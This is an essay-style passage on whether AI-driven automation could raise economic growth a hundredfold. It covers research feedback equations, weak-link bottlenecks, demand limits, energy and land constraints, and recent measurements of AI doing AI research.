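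The only known systems that copy themselves fast enough for a hundredfold jump in growth are living things. The fastest algae and cyanobacteria double every couple of hours in good conditions, hundreds of times faster than the jump requires, so very rapid self-copying from sunlight and simple chemicals is physically possible. But Binder points out that algae cannot generate electricity, maintain a large, stable structure or move energy over long distances. An economy needs machines that can do all of this and also make everything needed to build more machines.

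## Growth theory: research that speeds up research

An economy run by robots could double in about a year with today's production methods, but a hundredfold jump in the growth rate would need machines faster than any built today. Research produces better machines, and it can speed up as technology improves, because a richer society can support more scientists and better computers can do part of their work. Economists describe this feedback with a short equation, in which whether growth slows down or keeps accelerating depends largely on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

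### The ideas equation

Let A be the level of technology, meaning how much an economy can produce from a given amount of labor and equipment. Let S be research effort, counted in people or in machines that do the same work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a standard form of the equation:

growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c only sets the scale. The power λ measures how much progress speeds up when there are more researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate one another's work. The power β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the percentage rate at which the same researchers can improve it.

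If S stays constant and β is above zero, technology keeps improving but its growth rate falls towards zero. If S grows at a steady rate n, growth settles at

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × n

because at that rate the extra researchers exactly offset the growing difficulty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes research effort to have grown by about 4% a year since 1930, alongside productivity growth of 1.25%. Dividing one by the other gives a λ/β of about 0.31. This ratio is the return to research: 1% more research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 0.31%.

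Growth can accelerate only if better technology also brings more research effort. Suppose S rises in proportion to A^k. Substituting this into the equation gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(kλ − β)

Growth fades if kλ is smaller than β, holds steady if they are equal and accelerates if kλ is larger. In the simplest case k is 1, meaning that doubling technology doubles research effort. Growth then accelerates only if the return to research is above 1. The return for the whole economy is less than a third.

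### How sudden an acceleration would be

If kλ − β is 0.5, the growth rate rises with the square root of the technology level. Technology must then become 10,000 times better before growth is a hundred times as fast. Even a tenfold rise in the growth rate requires technology 100 times better.

Going from one growth rate g to another then takes

2 × (1/g at the start − 1/g at the end) years

As with the hyperbolic curves fitted to past output, the growth rate rises slowly at first and then much faster. If technology improves by 1% a year at first, its growth rate takes 198 years to rise a hundredfold, and the first tenfold rise takes 180 of those years. A different starting rate changes the total time but not these proportions.

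A loop of this kind gives plenty of warning relative to its own speed. If output rises in proportion to technology, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, so the first one-year doubling follows one that took 17 months. This easily counts as gradual under Christiano's test. A smooth acceleration counts as abrupt only if every doubling of output more than quadruples the growth rate.

The wait can still be short in a field that already improves quickly. By one estimate, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability to a third each year. With the same square-root feedback, that pace would rise a hundredfold in about 22 months, whereas the same process would take generations in the whole economy. The software would have to become 10,000 times more efficient along the way, and nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible.

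### The loop that broke around 1880

Davidson argues that the long acceleration ended because, after about 1880, extra output no longer brought extra people with ideas. The same equation fits this explanation. The earlier loop, in which output brought people, people brought ideas and ideas raised output, was strong because everyone can use an idea at once, as when a second factory copies a solar panel design without taking it away from the first.

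After births fell, research effort kept growing, but faster growth in output no longer made it grow faster. In that case, the equation gives steady growth. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that exponential population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of incomes since then. If so, growth should slow this century as population growth slows. AI systems that could replace workers and researchers would restore the feedback between output and research, because output could buy more of them.

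The evidence that this loop operated in the distant past is thin. Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BC, and found that their ranking by technology level in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by starting population. But that is only five cases, and as Davidson notes, Eurasia may also have had better plants and animals to domesticate.

Another explanation for the end of the acceleration is that ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. Davidson tested this in several growth models and found that growth would have kept accelerating, despite the measured difficulty of finding ideas, if population had continued to respond to output. The fall in births would have ended the acceleration even if ideas had been easier to find. He concludes that the fall in births was probably decisive but thinks it is reasonable to remain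 unsure.

Theory also gives less support to steady growth than its long record might suggest. Most models produce constant growth only if their parameters meet an exact condition, such as kλ = β, and there is usually no reason to expect that they will. This left Davidson more inclined to see the past century's steady growth as a temporary phase that will give way to either acceleration or stagnation.

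He puts the probability of explosive growth, about a tenfold rise in the growth rate, at more than 10% by 2100. This combines a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a more than one-third chance that it then causes explosive growth. He gives no probability for a hundredfold rise.

### Conditions for a true singularity

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, works out which kinds of automation would make growth accelerate without limit. It distinguishes a "Type I" explosion, in which the growth rate rises forever but is always finite, from a "Type II" explosion, a mathematical singularity in which output becomes infinite at a definite date. A hundredfold jump in the growth rate requires neither, but the conditions for these explosions show when the feedback is strong enough to produce one.

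| What machines do | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All production, but no research | Technology keeps improving | Type I |
| All research, while people make the goods | Return to research above 1 | Type II |
| Part of both, and they substitute fairly easily for people | b × r > 1 − a | Type II |

In the last row, a is the share of production tasks that machines do, b is their share of research tasks, and r is the return to research.

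A Type I explosion can be very slow. Once machines do all the production, the growth rate rises roughly in proportion to technology. If technology improves by 1% a year, the growth rate takes about 230 years to rise tenfold.

Automating research alone does not produce a singularity at the economy-wide return of 0.31. People would still make the goods, so research effort could grow only about as fast as technology, and each round of the loop would be weaker than the last. AI might remove only one of the two reasons Aghion and colleagues give for ideas getting harder to find. Human researchers need more and more years of study to reach the frontier, while an AI system may be able to absorb far more of what is known. The other reason is that the easy discoveries in a field may already have been made, which would slow AI researchers too.

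Partial automation can be enough for a singularity when machines work in both research and production. With a return of 0.31, the condition in the last row holds if machines do all research and 69% of production, or about 76% of each. The published proof of this result contained an error. Charles Jones has marked it in his own copy and credits Philip Trammell with a correct proof. The result depends on a large enough quantity of machine work being able to make up for the remaining human work. If it cannot, a singularity requires full automation, because the scarce human tasks limit everything else.

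A lack of incentives could also stop the process. Aghion and colleagues describe a case in which machines do the first step of every invention and people must finish it. If new inventions replace old ones almost at once, nobody earns anything by finishing one, and innovation tapers off.

### Returns to research on AI itself

Research on AI may pay off better than research in general. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, find that AI progress can sustain its own acceleration if the product of three numbers is above 1:

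- the return to research on algorithms;
- the percentage by which effective research effort rises when AI ability rises by 1%;
- the percentage by which AI ability rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

They estimate the return by dividing growth in efficiency by growth in research effort. Neither is known precisely. The studies they review put the yearly gain in efficiency at 3-fold, 3.5-fold or 10-fold. Staff at leading companies has grown 2- to 3-fold a year, and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If research effort has grown 3-fold a year, the three efficiency estimates imply returns of 1.0, 1.1 and 2.1. All three are far above 0.31, but even if AI did all the research, the lowest would be exactly at the threshold between steady growth and acceleration.

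*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) splits the feedback into two parts. Better AI can do a larger share of research tasks, and more efficient AI can do more work on the same computers. The estimated returns are 3.45 for the first part (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for the second (0.45 to 2.52). Both estimates are above the threshold of 1, but the intervals are wide enough that both returns could be below it.

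Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the strength of the whole loop now, while people still do much of the work. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. For acceleration to sustain itself, each one-point gain would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the increase in productivity per point has been around 9%, though it seems to be rising.

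A feedback loop below the threshold still speeds up progress, as long as companies keep adding staff and computers. If x is the strength of the loop, with 1 as the threshold, progress eventually becomes 1/(1 − x) times as fast as it would be without the feedback. The estimate of 9% corresponds to an x of about 0.6, which makes progress two and a half times as fast. A hundredfold speed-up would need an x of 0.99. Feedback below the threshold is therefore very unlikely to speed up progress a hundredfold, even in AI software.

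A loop that crosses the threshold may drop back below it. For example, some programs that run on AI chips already achieve half their maximum possible efficiency, so further research can at most double it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of its own design that computers can easily test, then progress slows until AI can improve the rest.

### How much AI research AI now does

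*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how better AI systems act as a larger research workforce, which builds still better systems. AI companies are beginning to measure this mechanism. Duplicated effort and shortages of computing power or data could slow the process.

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how far its model Claude has taken over the company's AI research and development. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, grouped them into categories, and had Claude rate how far AI had taken over each kind of work. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad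 request while a person supervised. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of the measured work ran without people.

If the 26% of the work that Claude led took no human time, researchers could do about 1.35 times as much in the same hours. AI would have to take over 99% of the work to produce a hundredfold gain this way. The 1.35 figure probably understates the help researchers get, since Claude also speeds up tasks that it does not lead. But Claude supplied the ratings behind the 26%, so that share may be too high.

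In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often AI agents succeed at research tasks. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share of two- to four-hour tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four- to eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The agents' abilities are also uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the harder tasks in writing code to run finished models.

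Choosing what to investigate has been harder to automate, though this may be changing. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgment. They sampled ideas from the development of GPT-6 Astra and credited people with them. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's agent Codex had helped produce key insights.

The amount of work that agents do is a poor measure of progress. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human labor, according to an earlier OpenAI post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). But OpenAI did not expect overall progress to speed up as much, because computing power and the tasks hardest to automate would increasingly limit it.

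The best evidence on results comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks AI assistance probably explains most of the speed-up, but it had no controlled experiment to settle the question, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. One would expect a speed-up of about two times from a feedback loop that is real but still below the threshold.

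### From faster AI research to a faster economy

These figures describe progress in AI, while the world economy is still growing at about 3% a year. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The loop requires only narrow ones. AI could become far better than people at optimising software, where computers can quickly check the results, and still lack the data for much other practical work.

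Aghion and colleagues make a similar distinction between mental and physical work. If an AI system improved its own intelligence without limit, output would also grow without limit only if the economy could do without physical tasks, or if the AI could make those tasks radically more productive. They consider it uncontroversial that physical tasks are essential. Anton Korinek, reviewing Davidson's report, suggested that a virtual economy of AI systems might grow explosively while the human economy it interacted with did not.

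The ideas equation shows how much research such a change would take. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a decade in which AI's research effort first matches that of all people combined and then grows about fivefold a year. Productivity rises roughly 50-fold over the decade, which would take more than 300 years at the present pace. On average, productivity still grows only about 31 times as fast as now. To keep it growing a hundred times as fast, research effort would have to increase about 55-fold every year.

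Even this depends on a formula that no one has tested at such speeds. The same work mentions an alternative in which ideas never get harder to find, but the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Under that formula, if the world started with a million researchers and research effort grew fivefold each year for ten years, the growth rate would only slightly more than double. Research effort has never grown nearly that fast, so we can't tell from past data which formula would hold.

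Research increases growth much more when machines also do the production, because each improvement lets the economy build more machines, including ones that do research. Growth then accelerates even if ideas keep getting harder to find at the current rate. So Davidson can accept the evidence that research productivity is falling and still think that full automation could cause explosive growth.

The next table combines the ideas equation with fully automated production. It assumes that better technology makes all equipment proportionally more productive, that research effort grows as fast as the stock of machines, and that productivity growth has already adjusted to that growth in research effort.

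| Growth when the loop takes hold | Years to a hundredfold rate, return of 0.31 | Years, return of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year, as today | 141 | 67 |
| 30% a year | 15 | 7 |
| Doubling every 14 months | 6 | 3 |

The starting speed matters more than the return to research. In one of Binder's estimates, a robot economy using present methods doubles every 14 months. That is already about 20 times today's growth rate, and all of it comes from machines copying themselves. To reach a hundredfold increase, research then only has to make equipment about five times as productive. If productivity growth were still near its present rate when the robots took over, productivity growth would need several more years to catch up.

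Without automated production, people in factories, in mines and on building sites would have to multiply their output about 19-fold every year using only better designs and instructions. The research loop could therefore plausibly cause a hundredfold jump only if combined with machines that can reproduce quickly. Even then, with the lower return, output would grow nearly 900-fold in the six years before the economy reached the hundredfold rate, and some essential input could run out first.

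## Bottlenecks, delays and physical limits

Machines that copy themselves and improve their own designs could in theory make the economy grow a hundred times as fast as it does today, but some tasks, materials or permits may not keep up, and everything that depends on them would have to wait. Economists have mostly raised this objection against a tenfold jump in the growth rate, where its strength depends on how easily people can replace one product with another. The objection is stronger against a hundredfold jump, because even a few slow tasks could prevent growth that fast. Shortages of energy and land would end such growth within a few years, but they need not stop it from starting.

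### How a fast-growing sector loses its weight

Dietrich Vollrath, an economist at the University of Houston who reviewed Davidson's report, put the chance of explosive growth in world output at about zero. His main reason was demand. Growth in total output is an average of the growth in each product, weighted by how much people spend on it. If factories become far better at making refrigerators, refrigerators get cheaper, but few families want many of them. They spend the money they save on holidays, surgery or classes, whose production improves slowly. Refrigerators then count for less in the average, and overall growth falls towards that of the slow products, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

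How quickly this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution. If it is 1, each product keeps a constant share of spending, however cheap it gets. If it is below 1, products whose output grows faster take a shrinking share. The next table uses an elasticity of 0.5 and starts with 90% of spending on products whose output grows a hundred times as fast as today's economy, and 10% on products whose output still grows at 3% a year.

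| Years | Fast products' share of spending | Total growth, as a multiple of today's rate | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 68 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 32% | 33 | 7 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 3.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1 | 11 |

After three years, total growth is almost back to normal, although the fast products are still multiplying 19-fold a year. The economy is about ten times as large as it would otherwise have been. If workers and equipment could move freely into the slow sector, the slowdown would take twice as long and the gain would be 100-fold, but growth would still return to about 3%.

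Vollrath also distinguished productivity growth from output growth. If productivity rose by 30% a year and a third of that reached wages, someone who started work at 21 would earn four times as much by 35 and could retire. People might take most of the gain as free time. He put the chance of explosive productivity growth at perhaps 20%, far above his figure for output.

Davidson replied that the average person in the world earns about a sixth of the average American income, so catching up would raise output sixfold before demand ran out. He added that countries competing for military power would not buy fewer weapons just because the price fell. Robots could also do all the work while people rested, and could carry out medical research, which people always want more of. Vollrath accepted much of this, and conceded that demand might not stop productivity growth until productivity had risen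 100- or 1,000-fold. After a hundredfold jump in its growth rate, an economy would complete the sixfold catch-up in about seven months and a 1,000-fold rise in 28. If Vollrath's limit is that high, it would shorten the period of faster growth but would not prevent the jump.

### Weak links in a model of automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the same reasoning to tasks instead of products. Every task in their model is essential, and total output can never exceed what the scarcest task allows. They call the scarce tasks weak links. Suppose that AI makes some tasks infinitely productive, and that those tasks now account for a share s of total costs. Output then rises by a factor of

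(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would make the country about 2% richer. Infinitely productive machines in a third of the economy, roughly half of all paid work, would add 18% if σ is 0.3 and 50% if it is 0.5. If σ is 0.75, output would more than triple.

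The formula also gives the share of the economy that AI would have to make infinitely productive within a year to produce one year of very fast growth.

| Elasticity between tasks | Share needed for 30% growth | Share needed for growth at a hundredfold rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 46% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 95% |
| 0.75 | 8% | 63% |

Growth could be explosive for a year while people still did most of the work, even at the lowest elasticity in the table. A hundredfold jump in the growth rate for a year would require nearly complete automation, unless tasks can replace one another fairly easily. These figures assume that nobody moves from automated tasks to the remaining ones. If people did move, the gain would be larger.

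To study past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several American industries and estimate when machines took over each one. Companies switch a task to machines when the two ways of doing it cost the same, so the switch itself gains nothing. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. Across American business, the gap has been at least 3.6 percentage points a year. If machines had kept only the tasks they already did in 1950, the country would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then. Jones and Tonetti call the ChatGPT estimates "heroic", and the results depend heavily on them. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

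They then simulate the future, with automation speeding up research as well as production.

| Tasks that only people can do | Machines improve as in business as a whole | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| 3% forever | Growth rises for at least 75 years, then falls towards 0.5% a year | Growth rises much faster, then also falls |
| A share that shrinks towards zero | 2.5% growth by 2075, and eventually 19% | Infinite income around 2060 |
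| None after some date | Growth explodes, but only after 2100 | Infinite income around 2060 |

In the left-hand column, the three futures look the same for 75 years, so growth statistics would not show which one was under way. The right-hand column begins with growth of 4.2% a year in 2020, about twice the actual American rate, and approaches 10% by 2040. (A blog post, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), puts that scenario at 13% by 2040, and its author expects at least 30% because automation will come sooner.)

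The middle row depends on the strength of the feedback between automation and research, where 1 is the threshold for runaway growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate 0.95 for business as a whole and 2.06 for computers. Steady growth at a hundred times today's rate would require a value of about 0.997, which would be a remarkable coincidence. In the runaway case, their simplified formula implies that the growth rate passes a hundred times today's about four months before income becomes infinite. The model therefore allows a hundredfold rate almost only as a brief stage before infinite income, which nobody takes literally.

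Much of the disagreement is over the value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, while Epoch AI's model uses the equivalent of about 0.6. In simulations with that model, Potlogea and Ho find that growth may exceed 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated, though growth above 30% requires automating 50 to 70%. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on estimates of 0.45 to 0.87, but those measure how easily capital replaces labor in the whole economy. That elasticity should be higher than σ, because companies can respond to expensive labor by automating more tasks. The lower figure of 0.3 therefore seems more plausible for σ, though nobody has measured it directly.

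Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as an account of past growth but doubts that it describes AI. In the model, a new idea improves machines equally at every task, but companies would direct research at whatever was holding them back. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers that could multiply faster than people. Adding these features would weaken the bottlenecks, though Coey admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, still expects that growth will not speed up until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

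### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are exploding, and that a standard textbook model can turn this into explosive growth. They still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4 to 5% more reasonable. (Moll and Imas have also bet money against very fast American growth.) In their view, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

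- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make, and not on messy jobs, human company or scarce materials.
- Someone buys the output, and companies invest to produce it.
- AI does not cause cyberattacks that destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The assumption about spending is Vollrath's argument again. Imas said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a "relational sector", meaning goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved, might stay scarce. The worry about buyers is older. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, on Imas's website, quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argued that workers are also the customers, so an economy that automates their jobs must eventually decline. That does not follow if the owners of the machines, or governments,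 spend the income instead. Charles Jones makes the related point that a cyberattack can do great harm by damaging a single weak link, such as the financial system.

If each of the five assumptions independently had a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be only 17%. But they are not independent, since AI good enough to automate research would probably also automate other work quickly. It is also unclear whether double-digit growth needs all five. In one of Binder's estimates, a robot economy using today's technology grows by more than 30% a year even after people consume part of its output. A hundredfold jump comes much closer to requiring explosive progress in research, because the fastest existing production methods that Binder found are still too slow.

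Moll and Imas advise people to think about levels before growth rates. Someone who expects to be twice as rich in 15 years is predicting growth of 4.7% a year, and someone who expects to be ten times as rich is predicting 16.6%. This is a good check on forecasts of steady growth. It is less useful for judging a hundredfold jump in the growth rate, because 15 years at the new rate would multiply output about 18 quintillion times, and nobody expects the jump to last that long.

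### Nine objections and their weights

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how likely each of nine objections is to prevent growth of 30% a year, assuming AI can do most human work.

| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The economic and military rewards are too large for lasting worldwide restrictions | 10–33% |
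| Land, energy or other inputs run short | There is room for output to rise at least 100-fold | 10–33% |
| Automation is slow | The last tasks that machines take over add the most output | 10–33% |
| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | People would have to keep a large share of tasks | 10–33% |
| Statistics miss the growth | Past errors were small, and agencies would adapt | 10–33% |
| Research is harder than expected | Enough AI workers could raise growth without better technology | 1–10% |
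| People prefer goods and services from other people | Output could still rise at least eightfold | 1–10% |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | None of them could replace workers in general | 1–10% |
| Physics limits output | The limits are thousands of times above present use | 1–10% |

None of the nine objections looks decisive alone, but together they make a strong case. If they were independent, the chance that all nine fail would be between 9% and 57%. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate 33% to 66%, because they think the objections tend to fail together. AI clever enough to get around one bottleneck would probably get around others.

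They expect regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been patchy, more than the strict rules on nuclear power. During the Industrial Revolution, Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and machinery from being exported. Smugglers defeated the bans, and Parliament had repealed them by the 1840s.

Several of the replies are much weaker as defenses of a hundredfold jump. Suppose full automation eventually raises output 10,000-fold. Output would grow 26% a year if that gain were spread over 40 years and 36% a year if it were spread over 30, so even slow automation comes close to explosive growth. To reach a hundredfold rate, the whole gain would have to arrive in about three years. Similarly, an eightfold rise in output is a good answer to doubts about a tenfold acceleration, but it could sustain a hundredfold one for only eight months.

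Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate from history how often new bottlenecks appear. Growth has sped up by about one and a half orders of magnitude since the farming era, before the slowdown in population growth became a bottleneck. They infer a 40% chance that another bottleneck would appear before growth sped up tenfold, though they lower this figure after considering details about land, energy and capital. The same rule gives 57% for a hundredfold acceleration. One past bottleneck is very little to base a rule on, but the estimate is right to rise with the size of the acceleration, since a larger one has more chances to fail.

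The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) criticizes the growth model behind Erdil and Besiroglu's case. It argues that extra AI workers would be worth less and less, and that an idea for making better pizza may do nothing for hamburgers, so increasing returns in one industry need not mean increasing returns for the whole economy. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth can still accelerate if doubling the other inputs less than doubles output. But how far output can fall short of doubling depends on the returns to research, which they take from estimates for today's economy, and the critics expect those returns to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough.

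### What AI has done to output so far

Current evidence shows bottlenecks limiting the gains from AI, though in an economy where people still do most tasks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Writing code is only one step in producing software that people want, and the other steps did not speed up as much.

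Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found something similar in a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% had a longer backlog of untested ideas than before, and about 25% had a shorter one. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking. These are the scientists' own impressions, but thinking of an experiment faster does not reduce the time it takes to run.

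The AI boom has had a small effect on the American economy. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centers had raised output by about 0.3%. Most of the equipment is imported, so the spending adds little to American production. Including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom raises the estimate to 0.6%. These are gains in the level of output, and they come from extra spending rather than higher productivity. Furman sees some signs that productivity has also risen, but calls them "debatable and not large".

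Forecasts for the next few years differ widely even when economists use nearly the same formula. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs. Daron Acemoglu multiplies the share of the economy that AI could affect (20%), the share of the affected tasks worth automating (23%), the cost savings (27%) and labor's share of the value (53.5%), and gets a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use 60%, 50%, 40% and 57%, and get 6.8%. In a model by Anton Korinek and colleagues, the annual productivity gain ranges from 0.12 to 2.10 percentage points, depending on the scenario.

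Acemoglu's formula can't test for explosive growth. Even if AI could do every task at no cost, multiplying its four numbers would give a one-time gain of little more than half of present output. The formula leaves out machines that build more machines and research that speeds up research, so a low result doesn't show whether those mechanisms would work.

### Delays that matter only at high speed

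Hanson pointed out in his 1998 paper that faster computers do not speed up the physical processes around them. Many of those processes take a fixed time, which hardly matters when the economy grows slowly. The next table shows how much output grows during several such delays.

| Delay | At 3% growth | At 30% growth | At a hundredfold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks, such as a sea voyage | 0.2% | 2% | 25% |
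| 6 months, such as a quick permit | 1.5% | 14% | 4.4-fold |
| 1 year, such as building a factory | 3% | 30% | 19-fold |
| 5 years, such as a long medical trial | 16% | 3.7-fold | 2.6 million-fold |

At 30% growth, the delays are a minor problem. Erdil and Besiroglu find that even a lag of a few years in installing new AI workers only slightly lowers growth in their model. After a hundredfold jump in the growth rate, a factory that took a year to build would open in an economy 19 times as large as the one it was designed for. A period of such growth could begin and end before a five-year medical trial reported its results.

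Companies can shorten some delays by building near their suppliers, using smaller factories or making parts in advance. Running a thousand experiments at once produces more results, but the first results don't arrive any sooner. Simulation helps where scientists already understand the process well, but it helps less with questions such as how a new material ages or whether a drug is safe over several years. A fast economy would have to do without such answers or rely on designs that nobody had tested for long.

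Regulation is the delay that people could most easily impose or remove. If each new factory needed a permit that took six months, and had to wait for the previous factory, output could not double every 12 weeks wherever the rule applied. To prevent such growth worldwide, the rule would have to apply almost everywhere, because a region that began with 1% of world output and grew at a hundredfold rate would match the rest of the world in about 19 months. Other governments would therefore have a strong reason to copy the region or stop it.

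Cheap energy would not remove these delays. Hanson noted that even nearly free electricity would make little difference at first, because customers pay mostly for delivery rather than production. Companies would need new power lines and new equipment designed around cheap power before they could benefit much.

### Two years to use all the sunlight

The world now uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. Energy use could therefore grow 6,100-fold, or double between 12 and 13 times, before it matched all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If energy use grew in step with output, it would reach that limit in a little under two years with output doubling every 8 weeks, and in just under three years with output doubling every 12 weeks. At 30% annual growth it would take 33 years, and at 3% almost 300.

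Better data on available energy would hardly change when growth ends. Erdil and Besiroglu give two estimates of how far energy use could expand, one about ten times the other. If energy use doubled every 8 weeks, that difference would move the end of growth by only about six months. Continued improvements in energy efficiency would extend growth more. If energy use grew only half as fast as output, output could double twice as many times before reaching the same energy limit.

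Nuclear power would not remove the limit for an economy that stayed on Earth. Energy from sunlight would mostly have warmed the planet anyway, but nuclear energy adds heat. If it added as much heat as the Earth now absorbs from the sun, the temperature at which the Earth radiates heat into space would have to rise by almost 50°C.

Land could run short sooner. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land. If output doubled every 8 weeks and the area used per unit of output stayed the same, built-up areas would cover all the habitable land in about 11 months. Taller buildings, denser factories, and building on the sea or in deserts would ease that limit.

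These limits cap the total number of doublings, not their speed. The peak growth rate depends on how fast machines can reproduce, and the supply of sunlight doesn't prevent them from doubling every 12 weeks at first. Hanson's earlier eras lasted seven to ten doublings, so another era of that length would fit within the energy limit.

An economy that speeds up gradually uses up much of its room to increase energy use before growth peaks. On the hyperbolic curve that Roodman fitted to past output, growth becomes a hundred times as fast only after output has risen about 4,300-fold. If energy use kept pace with output, there would be room for less than one further doubling. Energy is therefore a serious objection to a hundredfold increase in the growth rate after a long acceleration, but a weak objection to a sudden jump, which could reach full speed before output had doubled.

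### Whether gross domestic product would show the change

Statisticians might not record a hundredfold jump in growth even if factories achieved one. Growth in gross domestic product (GDP), a country's share of gross world product, depends on how much each product's quantity grows and on its share of spending. If a product accounts for 20% of spending and its quantity rises by 1%, it adds 0.2 percentage points to growth. In the earlier example with two kinds of products, the fast-growing ones make up only 2.5% of spending after two years, so total growth is 3.5 times today's even though their output is still growing a hundred times as fast as today's economy.

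The economist Philip Trammell argues that once robots can do general work and copy themselves, prosperity could explode without an explosion in GDP, or the other way round. One reason is that when people start buying a new product, they spend less on older goods, including those whose output is growing fastest, so the fast-growing goods count for less in measured GDP growth. Measured growth may then fall even though people are much better off. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* calls the overall effect ambiguous for this reason, but still considers growth above 10% a year much more likely than not once AI is advanced enough.

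Erdil and Besiroglu worry less about measurement. Later revisions of growth figures in large rich countries have not shown a consistent bias, and including free online content would have raised American growth by only about 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014. This evidence is reassuring about measuring a tenfold acceleration. But at a hundredfold rate, the economy would more than double between quarterly reports, and statisticians would have to compare prices for goods that had barely existed three months earlier.

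Physical quantities would be easier to interpret than GDP. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest energy use, computer chip production and military strength as alternatives. If the world's energy use rose from 20 to 40 terawatts in 12 weeks, people could conclude that something extraordinary had happened without first settling how to value new products.

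## How to weigh a jump that nobody can explain

Growth theory allows a hundredfold jump in the growth rate, but nobody has shown how to build an economy that would produce one. A robot economy using production methods that exist or once existed might double every four months at best, but the jump requires doubling every 12 weeks. The hundredfold figure comes from Hanson's pattern, so a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give a pattern whose cause is unknown.

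A forecast from Hanson's pattern is an outside view, which means it is based on how often similar things have happened before, and it has only two or three precedents. An inside view starts instead from an explanation of what would cause this particular jump.

### What the pattern has in its favor

A forecaster who ignored any speed-up that nobody could explain beforehand would have missed two, the start of farming and the start of industry. By Hanson's figures, a forager predicting the first would have had to believe that a population doubling every quarter of a million years would soon double every 900 years. An observer in 1600 could hardly have derived the modern growth rate. Historians still disagree about why industry began, so a forecaster who insisted on an agreed explanation would still not have one.

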